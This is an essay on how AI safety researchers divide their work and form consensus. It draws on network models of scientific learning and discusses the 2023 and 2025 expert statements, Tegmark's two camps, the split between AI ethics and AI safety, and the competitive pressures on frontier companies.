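Researchers can agree that one theory is more promising and still divide their work, since believing a theory differs from pursuing it. Kitcher accepts the distinction but points out that pursuing the less likely theory makes sense only for a member of a community that will share the result, not for someone who only wants true beliefs of their own. Geology benefited because Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, although physical calculations seemed to rule it out. Du Toit turned out to be right, but Kitcher says much the same of Joseph Priestley, who was wrong. Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning materials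 supposedly released, after nearly every other chemist had abandoned it, and so gave the theory every chance to succeed.

### How shared results can mislead a field

Kitcher's chemists know the odds of each method, whereas real researchers have to learn them from their own results and one another's. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, asked whether they learn better when they share more. He adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which works as follows:

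1. An old treatment for a disease cures half of all patients. A new one cures either 50.1% or 49.9%, and nobody knows which.
2. Each doctor starts with a random estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better, and uses it if the estimate is above 50%.
3. In every round, each doctor gives the treatment they prefer to 1,000 patients and counts the cures.
4. Each doctor looks at these results and at those of certain colleagues, their "neighbours" in the network, and revises the estimate by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.
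5. The rounds continue until every doctor has given up the new treatment or every doctor is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

Doctors learn nothing about the new treatment from patients on the old one. If all the doctors give up the new treatment, they stop producing the evidence that could show them they were wrong to do so.

Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two test it. The treatment is better, but both get a discouraging result. Each test has a 40% chance of such a result if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so two discouraging results occur 16% of the time when the treatment is better. When all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now thinks the new treatment is probably better,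 so nobody tests it again. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have run another test.

Zollman simulated three ways for a group to share results, running each 10,000 times at every group size. In a ring, each person sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one person also exchanges results with everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. Among groups of up to about ten, those arranged in a ring found the better treatment most often and those in a complete network least often. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six people. Groups that used a smaller share of their possible links were more reliable, and this share predicted success better than any other common measure.

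In a dense network, a run of unlucky results reaches everyone in the same round and can turn them all away from the better option. In a sparse network, those results discourage a few people, while others who haven't seen them keep testing that option. But good results also spread slowly in a sparse network such as a ring, and the complete networks that reached the right answer got there much sooner.

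The variety has to end eventually, or the doctors will never use what they have learned. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, showed that a group can keep its variety for a while by limiting information or by starting with extreme beliefs that take a lot of evidence to change. A group that does both never agrees. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, warn that whatever keeps a community varied can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

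### When the effect disappears

The success rates of Zollman's two treatments differ by a tenth of a percentage point, so the treatments are very hard to tell apart. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the model with success rates for the better option from 50.1% to 70%, groups of four to 100 people, and one to 6,000 trials per person per round. They compared rings with complete networks and ran every combination at least 10,000 times.

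For ten people with 1,000 trials each, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it had vanished by 52.5%. The ring also helped larger groups less. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network got the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Rosenstock and her co-authors conclude that sparse communication helps only when learning is hard, because the group is small, each round brings little data, or the options are nearly equal, and that otherwise it just slows people down. They never found the complete network more reliable in this model, so their results narrow Zollman's finding but don't reverse it.

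AI safety may well be in the hard region, because each agenda in the yearly survey has only a few dozen people working on it, sometimes fewer, and it is difficult to observe at all whether a method succeeds at controlling very capable systems. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which model fits a given real community, let alone which settings. In a variant by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, complete networks do better than rings when people try the option they consider worse often enough.

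Funders could therefore pay a few people to keep testing an unpopular method and publish everything, without discouraging researchers from talking to one another. Other simulations produce useful variety without secrecy. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that mavericks make the followers around them more productive, so a mixture of the two is ideal in many areas of research. In Wu's *Better than Best*, groups whose members switch to any better solution they come across can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one.

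### When agreement is evidence

An outsider who finds a field in agreement can't tell at a glance whether its members followed good evidence or all gave up on the better option after some early bad luck. Even a large majority of perfectly rational people can be wrong. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. You are fourth, and the three people before you have all said "red", but you draw two blue marbles and one red.

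The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles. With your own draw, the count is either three each or four to two for red, so you already lean towards red. The second person's "red" adds a little. The third person's adds almost nothing, since they would have said "red" whatever they drew. You say "red" too, and so does everyone after you. The bag may be mostly blue, and the combined draws may even show it, but nobody can tell from the announcements. Groups in laboratory experiments have largely behaved as the model predicts. Some participants trusted their own draw instead, which helped the people who came after them.

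People may sign a consensus statement because they trust the judgement of those who signed before them. If the next thousand signatories relied on the first 50 in this way, their names add little evidence that the statement is true, though they do show how many people are willing to support it publicly.

The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed in 2013 that agreement is a good sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Researchers might also agree because they share a bias or have a common opponent. Miller gave three conditions that make such explanations less likely. The researchers should share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Several different kinds of evidence should appear to support the conclusion. The researchers should also be socially diverse, because people with different backgrounds and interests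 are less likely to share a bias.

The 2023 extinction statement meets these conditions only in part. Its signatories came from several professions and from both American and Chinese universities, but some ran the companies whose products they were warning about. They also did not all agree to the same thing, since Schneier signed without believing that AI could cause extinction. The statement cites no evidence, so readers must look elsewhere to learn whether different kinds of evidence support it. The list of names is strong evidence that many prominent experts were worried, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk.

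Experts may also agree in public because they think they ought to. John Beatty, a philosopher and historian of biology, described such a case in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). In the 1950s, a panel of American geneticists had to recommend how much radiation the public could safely receive. Its members disagreed, but they worried that they would lose credibility on a matter of great public importance if they argued openly. They had to choose between reporting their disagreement accurately and giving officials a position that the whole panel could accept. Officials can't tell from such a position what each member would have recommended alone, or how far apart the members were.

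### What outsiders gain from visible agreement

Officials still had to set a limit on radiation, and they could not have judged the genetics themselves. Legislators have the same difficulty with AI. President Biden's order on safety tests, for example, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Experts disagree about such thresholds, so a legislator who consults several of them may get conflicting advice. Some researchers favour the thresholds, some consider computing power a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures.

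Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that researchers should deliberately work towards agreement. He proposes that the NeurIPS conference set up a standing working group, hold debates on disputed questions, and survey its members before and after. He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists did too, and that people who dispute the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For instance, many experts accept that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged by what the release adds to existing dangers, even though they disagree about how much it adds.

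Visible disagreement may also make the public less receptive to research. *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake* (2025) cites three studies in which people who thought scientists disagreed were slightly less inclined to believe reported findings. An effect this small is a weak reason to hide a dispute, especially as the public may find out about it anyway.

Bommasani acknowledges that critics of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, his main example of success, say its search for agreement favours expected outcomes with numerical estimates and plays down extreme possibilities. This problem is particularly serious for AI safety because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A text limited to what they all accept could leave out the dangers that worry some of them most, unless the drafters also report the dissent, as in a joint assessment.

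### How AI safety researchers divide their work

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field of AI safety recruits people and produces ideas. They examined online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority) have merged into one community. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other, and its members carry their ideas into companies, universities and government.

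If Ahmed and colleagues are right, agreement within this community partly fails Miller's diversity condition. People who found the field through the same forums and careers advisers may share assumptions that nobody around them questions. Forecasters who read one another's estimates before making their own are also like the people with the marbles.

Their study is qualitative, so it can show how ideas circulate but not how many researchers hold them or whether the ideas are false. It also concentrates on places where effective altruists are prominent. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected mostly technical papers, and the researchers who wrote them may have little to do with any of those places. People with similar backgrounds can still disagree about a great deal, as McLean's 17 experts did about how a catastrophe would happen and whether to slow AI down.

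In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and AI ethics about research with human participants, a neglected kind of work. They surveyed 93 people, of whom 32 were mainly technical researchers, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on philosophical or ethical questions. They also interviewed 17 people from the same four groups.

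In every group, respondents valued research with human participants more than they practised it. Technical researchers favoured it less than those who study AI in its social setting, and collaborated least with other disciplines. The main obstacle overall was lack of time, followed by lack of money. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study of people using AI. Several junior researchers had supervisors who discouraged such work or saw no value in it. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

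Researchers in Kitcher's model move to a neglected method when it improves their chance of a prize. The people Bo and colleagues interviewed also had to consider what the method cost and what their supervisors would allow. Kitcher hoped that laboratory directors would lead their groups to neglected methods, but some of the interviewees' supervisors kept students away from one. Viola (2015) argues more generally in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science, along with individual incentives, help determine how a field divides its work.

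Bo and colleagues also warn against unifying the field from the top down, which they think could lead to "epistemic collapse" and academic gatekeeping. They seem to mean that whoever sets the common standards would decide which kinds of evidence count, and other kinds would disappear. This warning is their interpretation, not a measured result. Some interviewees had related worries. One said that fields shouldn't be expected to "flatten their differences completely", and another thought a conference meant for both communities still favoured safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

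The sample probably overstates the support for human research. Bo and colleagues all do research with human participants. They recruited mainly through that same conference and their own networks, and the people who agreed to an interview were likely already interested in the subject. Over 90% of the survey's respondents were in North America or Europe, and few worked in industry. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area, so the groups overlap more than the comparisons suggest.

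Dividing researchers among methods helps a field only if it can tell which method worked. Kitcher assumes that anyone can recognise a correct answer, but this is seldom true of a claim that a model is safe, so other teams would have to check it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. If checks are as rare as this pilot suggests, a field could try many methods without learning much about which to keep.

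### When a public request decides the research

A public request leaves researchers free to divide their work among different approaches as long as it doesn't name a method. For example, "Test frontier models before release" is compatible with every approach to testing. If the request named a particular benchmark, companies would pay for work on that benchmark and students would see that it offered jobs, so agreement on the request would become agreement on which research to do.

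Lawmakers often need the more specific version. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", and Bommasani would like researchers to agree on which evaluations qualify. Such a list would help regulators who can't judge the tests and spare developers from guessing. But if researchers settled on it after a few encouraging results, they could repeat the doctors' mistake, since hardly anyone would keep collecting evidence about the tests left out. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting a date to review the list and paying some researchers to keep working on the alternatives until then.

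## How an alliance splits over what it agreed

A regulator who draws up a list of approved safety tests has to decide what the tests should detect. People who campaigned together for "safety" may then discover that some of them meant protection from discrimination and others protection from extinction.

### Alliances around a word

Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, uses "conflationary alliance" to mean a group whose members conflate different ideas under one name. He noticed the pattern in conversations between 2008 and 2018, in which he asked dozens of people, mostly academics, to describe what they found in their own minds when they said they were conscious. He remembers about thirty of these conversations and 17 different answers, including the ability to examine one's own thoughts, the sense of where one's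 limbs are, and being awake. Nearly everyone valued whatever they had described, so they could agree that conscious beings matter. More than 80% seemed surprised when he told them what other people had said.

Critch lists "safety" and "alignment" among other words that people may conflate, but he doesn't argue either case. If he is right about "safety", an alliance might form and break up like this:

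1. One hundred people worry that AI will escape human control, 80 that it will treat people unfairly, and 60 that it will fail in hospitals and cars.
2. An organisation for "AI safety" recruits all 240. At its meetings everybody agrees that safety is important, and each member takes this as support for their own concern.
3. Someone asks what the organisation means by safety. If it picks one of the three concerns, it could lose at least 140 people, so most members have a reason to change the subject.
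4. A donor offers money for a single project, or a legislator asks for a draft law. The organisation now has to choose, and the members who lose feel that the others have betrayed them, although nobody lied.

The third step can happen without anyone planning it. Organisations that settle the question early tend to break up or stay small, which means that many of the large, old ones will be those that never settled it. A broad definition such as "reducing harm from AI" would keep all 240 people together for longer, but it would not help them choose a project.

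People in a conflationary alliance disagree about what they are asking for and don't know it. Sunstein's two judges, by contrast, strike down the same law for different reasons, but both know which law it is and each can read the other's opinion. Their agreement may still prove brittle, but neither would be surprised to learn what the other thinks, as members of a conflationary alliance would be.

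The introduction to Critch's essays on the subject, *Conflationary Alliances*, describes a continual tension between clarifying the word and keeping the alliance together. Critch's policy is to build an alliance on such a word only if he is willing to say openly that people may mean different things by it and that all the meanings deserve attention. A leader who does this turns the alliance into something close to Sunstein's kind of agreement, but some members may leave once they know what the others want.

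The evidence for the theory is thin. Critch reconstructed the interviews from memory, and they concern what people mean by consciousness, not how alliances behave. One of the forum's curators liked the idea but thought the essay would not persuade anyone who didn't already find it intuitive. Researchers also openly dispute the meaning of "AI safety", as when Harding and Kirk-Giannini compared three definitions, so academics at least show little reluctance to clarify it. The theory seems more likely to hold for campaigns, where the number of supporters matters more.

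### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement agreed on "mitigating" a risk. The head of an AI company could take this to mean building advanced AI more carefully than competitors would, while a campaigner could take it to mean preventing anyone from building it. Some signatories knew about this difference, including Yudkowsky, who had welcomed a broad alliance. But the public could not tell from the text which approach the signatories wanted.

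The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* came out on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In a single sentence, its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead ("strong public buy-in"). Neither condition alone would be enough to lift the prohibition.

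A paragraph of context above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of liberty to extinction. Like the Center for AI Safety in 2023, the organisers wanted to create common knowledge, in this case of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

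The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* also names Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking officer in the American military. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed too, and the organisers hoped their signatures would appeal to Donald Trump's supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

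That newsletter put the total at over 50,000 signatures. An undated copy of the statement's page lists 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015, more than four times as many as its pause letter had attracted. The institute confirms each address by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. Its polling found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

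The signatories interpreted the sentence differently. Russell told reporters that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers consider dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wanted AI that cures diseases and complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children and serves advertisements, none of which requires superintelligence. Someone who wants a permanent ban could sign alongside Russell because the sentence leaves open how likely the conditions are to be met.

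### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark wrote soon after the launch that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically think somebody will build it regardless, because of capitalism, weak regulation or competition with China, so their own company or country should do it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because the result could be uncontrollable, put people under total surveillance, or kill everyone.

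Members of both camps had signed the extinction statement, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. They had commercial reasons not to, but he thought predicting people's camp from who pays them would be too simple. In his view, the statement "conveniently separates the two groups". Most people he met, including senior decision-makers, knew only of a split between people for and against AI, and one of his main aims was to make them aware of the split between these two camps.

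He also wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding safety standards like those for medicines, which a company cannot sell until independent experts have approved its trial results. He expected companies to keep building powerful but controllable tools under such standards.

One of his supporters, using Critch's term, said the statement dissolved a "conflationary alliance" between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who do not. The supporter thought that the 2023 coalition had misled the public about how much its members agreed, and that losing half of it was an improvement. The supporter wanted to be able to tell the other half that their plan would kill everyone, which is hard to do while in a coalition with them.

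Many people asked Tegmark why the statement did not define its terms as carefully as a law would. He replied that lawyers and experts could settle the wording once there was enough political will for a ban. He compared this to laws against child pornography, where legislators first agreed broadly that they needed a ban and then defined "child" and "pornography".

The comparison only partly holds. Everyone could already recognise clear cases of child pornography, so the drafters only had to decide the marginal ones. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system, and a ban on developing one would have to stop people at some earlier stage. A law against training any system much more capable than today's would stop the main work of every frontier company, while a law covering only systems that already outperform everyone might apply too late. People who agree on the sentence could still disagree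 completely about which law they want, so the definition is a larger part of the policy than Tegmark's answer suggests.

### Why some people would not sign

The OpenAI employee who encouraged colleagues to sign the statement if they agreed with it considered it vague and hard to turn into law. The employee pointed out that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of how working on it differs from working on AI in general. A company training a larger general-purpose model could sincerely deny that it is developing superintelligence, and an inspector would have no test to prove otherwise.

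The same employee expected a prohibition to drive companies or nations to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety because outsiders could no longer see what they were building. This is a serious objection to a ban without inspections. But companies already keep much of their most advanced work private, and how much more secretive a ban would make them depends on how governments enforce it. The statement includes no plan for enforcement.

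Another critic had signed the 2023 statement and would happily have signed this one if it had stopped at the first condition. Long experience of referendums in California had made them sceptical of deciding critical questions by popular vote. They also thought that free speech, immigration and free markets existed partly because elites had defended them against public opinion. They accepted that "strong public buy-in" doesn't require a vote, but thought a vote or a poll was the most likely way to measure it.

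A defender could reply that the public would have a veto over one technology, not control of AI policy in general, and that people have a reasonable claim to a veto over something that might kill them. Still, the second condition lost the organisers at least one signature, as any added claim can. It probably gained them others, because it gives a say to people who distrust both scientists and technology companies.

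Other critics objected that they belonged to neither camp. One was annoyed that Tegmark seemed not to understand their position. This critic wanted people to try hard for global coordination and to invest in safety in case it failed, but didn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop on its own. Another agreed with Camp B that humanity was not ready for superintelligence and with Camp A that competition would make it extremely hard to stop. A third supported Camp B's campaign but expected it to fail, so they worked on making Camp A's systems less dangerous.

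These people are answering two questions that the labels combine:

| Position | Should all developers stop together? | Should a careful developer stop if others continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in any case | Yes | Yes |
| Stop only together | Yes | No |
| Keep building | No | No |

The statement concerns only the first question, so someone in the middle row could sign it. But they might also work for a frontier company and defend its decision to continue, which would put them in Tegmark's Camp A. In an informal online poll of 39 people interested in effective altruism, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause immediately, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was crossed, and 31% preferred some other regulation. Only 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American laboratory. The poll is too small to show how common each view is, but its answers spread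 along a range instead of forming two groups.

### Whether the statement caused the division

McLean's interviews and the reactions to the pause letter show that people disagreed about slowing down long before October 2025. The chief executives' refusal that year therefore revealed a division that the 2023 statement had not shown.

The labels could still have made the split worse. Several readers of Tegmark's account liked the distinction but disliked being asked which side they were on. One feared that talking about two groups would make them more real and leave less room for mixed opinions. Stix and Maas had similarly warned that the division between near-term and long-term concerns could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, even if it began as a misunderstanding. A researcher whom others put in Camp A may stop getting invitations from Camp B, hear fewer of its arguments, and end up with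 the views the label implied.

Nobody measured opinion just before and just after the statement, so this can't be tested directly. Later events are mixed evidence. By November 2026, when Tegmark signed the statement calling Anthropic reckless, the two sides were attacking each other by name. But Anthropic's planned sale of shares and a year of rapid progress in AI could explain those attacks even if the labels had no effect.

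In the same month, some people at the frontier companies moved towards Camp B. Amodei argued for giving the government the power to halt advanced development, which goes beyond a voluntary commitment, and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, an assumption Tegmark had used to define Camp A. None of these remarks amounted to endorsing the 2025 prohibition, but such movement would be surprising if the labels had hardened everyone's opinions.

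The statement probably revealed the division more than it deepened it. Tegmark's account of the camps carried a greater risk of deepening it, because it gave readers a way to interpret a missing name. The chief executives had refused a direct invitation, so their absence is meaningful. Most other non-signatories were never invited, and some objected only to the second condition.

### Ethics and safety as a second division

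The older split between AI ethics and AI safety involves different grievances. According to Bristow and colleagues, the Ethics side complains that Alignment researchers are a homogeneous, well-funded group who draw money and attention away from people AI is already harming. The Alignment side complains that its critics mock it without answering its arguments, and compares working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Alignment researchers mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while Ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

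Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separately the two groups work. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed.

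Among authors with more than one paper in the collection, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. The two sides are similar in size, so the figure would be about half if people chose co-authors without regard to side.

But the 83.1% depends on dividing people into two groups, and Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed. Their separate percentages for safety and ethics fit the overall figure exactly if every collaboration is either within one side or between the two. So they seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each to a side. If they did the latter, someone with three papers on safety and two on bias would count as a safety researcher, and that person's work with other mixed authors assigned to safety would count as evidence that the two sides are isolated.

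Roytburg and Miller also counted how many co-authorship links separate two researchers. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben with Carla, Ana and Carla are two links apart.

| Maximum number of links | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Five or fewer links connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random, the figure rose to 21.5%, so there is some barrier between the sides. But two ethics researchers are even less likely than a mixed pair to be connected within five links. Ethics researchers are evidently too scattered to form a tight bloc.

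Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the sides depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes from one side to the other. They present this as evidence that the connection is fragile and could vanish if those people left. But when the labels are randomized, the same 1% still lie on 52.9% of the routes. Most of this concentration must therefore come from a few prolific authors who connect everybody in the network, whatever their subject.

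They conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship alone can't establish this, because people may write separately when they attend different conferences, need different skills, or disagree. The pooled figures also can't show whether the gap widened between 2020 and 2025. The collection leaves out preprints, company reports and online forums, where much safety research appears.

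According to Roytburg and Miller, the dispute over resources limits collaboration between safety and ethics researchers, as does the complaint that ethics researchers often ask for things, such as justice or inclusivity, that an engineer can't easily build into a model. They would like the two groups to share tests, for example by requiring a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups of people fairly.

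Bristow and colleagues think the two stereotypes fit badly. They list nine questions on which people disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and whether openly released models will pose significant risks. Even if each question had only two answers, there would be 512 combinations. They also consider the usual labels misleading, because "near-term" harms such as discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and a "long-term" loss of control might cause serious harm within a decade.

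Their argument is compatible with the measurement, because people can hold varied opinions and still write papers mostly with colleagues from their own conferences. Roytburg and Miller could not have tested whether opinions vary in this way, since they began with two lists of terms and used the language model to label each paper as ethics, safety or neither. As with Tegmark's camps, a real division may be less tidy than its labels suggest, and repeating the labels may encourage people to conform to them.

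The two divisions also cut across each other. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of AI, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) along with Russell and Bengio. Its 34 principles include labels for AI-generated material and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), they also repeat the two conditions for lifting a halt to superintelligence. People from both the Ethics and Alignment sides can thus oppose the frontier companies' plans, while other Alignment researchers work for those companies.

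### Three cases of scientists and governments

People who regret these divisions often assume, as Stix and Maas do, that a united field would have more influence. Stix and Maas add that quarrels can "poison the well", because policymakers start to treat researchers as competing interest groups instead of experts with a common purpose. Their three historical cases give the assumption mixed support.

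In the dispute over nanotechnology, Drexler imagined tiny machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule, and Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate, insisted that such machines were impossible. Their published exchange in 2003 ended in personal accusations, which Stix and Maas think may have weakened the field's influence on policy.

Nanotechnology kept its political support despite the quarrel. In December 2003, the month the exchange came out, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. The field may have lost influence over how the technology developed, but nobody can observe what a more united field would have achieved. Most of Drexler's machines also remained hypothetical, so politicians had little reason to regulate them, however well the scientists behaved.

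The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is a better example of unity. The year before, leading biologists had asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and researchers complied. The conference participants agreed on safety precautions for resuming the work, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. According to Stix and Maas, the participants' willingness to hold an open discussion also stimulated public interest and better-informed debate among policymakers.

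The biologists did not agree on everything. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, argued at the Asilomar conference for ending the pause. The organisers made agreement easier by keeping biological weapons and the wider ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda. Above all, the people at Asilomar ran the laboratories, so they could stop the experiments themselves, and a government agency that funded much of the research could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Most signatories of the superintelligence statement control no AI laboratory, so they would have much less power even if they were equally united.

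The scientists who opposed missile defence argued that it would encourage each superpower to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Stix and Maas credit the scientists' unity with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty.

However, scientists were divided over missile defence. Edward Teller and other prominent physicists supported it, and experts testified against one another in Congress in 1969. The Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system that year. The treaty followed three years later, despite a public quarrel at least as bitter as the one over nanotechnology. The systems were also expensive, it was doubtful that they would work, and both governments had their own reasons to limit them.

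This case supports the claim that a faction that agrees on a specific policy can have influence even when the rest of its field opposes it, which is narrower than the claim Stix and Maas need. Tegmark could cite the missile scientists in favour of separating the camps, because the scientists did not wait for Teller to join them. Someone who wants to reunite the camps would do better to cite the biologists, whose agreement included most of the people able to carry out the dangerous experiments.

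The three cases Stix and Maas chose can show that a united group sometimes gets what it wants, and can suggest how, but they can't show how often this happens, because Stix and Maas did not look for united groups that failed or divided ones that succeeded. They mention one possible failure in passing. Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned for international control of nuclear energy, but the American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, failed when the Soviet Union refused it.

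Scientists also have more reason to settle their differences when a government is ready to listen, so the opportunity that made them successful may partly explain their unity. To separate the effect of unity from that of opportunity, a historian could collect every case in which scientists sought limits on a new technology, record how far they agreed before governments took an interest, and only then look at the outcomes.

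## How commercial stakes shape what people sign and study

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 ran university laboratories, and they lost mainly time by delaying their experiments. The people who could delay a frontier model work for companies that compete for customers and investors, and many own shares in their employer. These stakes influence what they sign and study, and make their signatures harder to interpret.

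### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies must each choose between slowing down and racing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to company A and the second is its value to company B, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 points by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing down and 2 points by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the American frontier companies.

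A company in this position can sincerely want both companies to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Promises don't solve the problem, because even a company certain that its rival would slow down could gain a point by racing. A penalty might solve it. If a regulator could detect racing and take more than 2 points from any company that raced, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival did. With a penalty between 1 and 2 points, slowing down is the better choice only if the rival slows down too, so each company also needs to be confident that the other will.

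Companies that face the same choice repeatedly could restrain each other by threatening to answer any breach by racing in every later round. A company that breaks the agreement gains one point now and loses one in each later round, so the threat works if each company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threat fails if a company can race in secret or expects that one breach would win the race permanently.

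Suppose company B cares little about safety and would get 1 point from joint restraint but 2 from a race. It might still sign a text asking for restraint. Say that signing gives it a reputational benefit worth 0.2 points and makes a binding rule 5 percentage points more likely. The rule would leave B one point worse off, so the expected loss from signing is 0.05 points, which is less than the benefit. If signing made the rule 30 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would be 0.3 points and B would refuse. Sincere and insincere companies may therefore both sign a request that is unlikely to succeed.

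A company that is ahead might also favour joint restraint because a rule that slows everyone equally would keep it in the lead. This motive could apply even if the company had no interest in safety.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 described much the same dilemma. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. But they said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

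The request is to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one. A signatory needn't believe that a slowdown is necessary now or ever will be, because the text says only that society "may need the option to buy time". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the letter's success largely to this distinction. He also thinks it helped that the drafters wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown" and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be.

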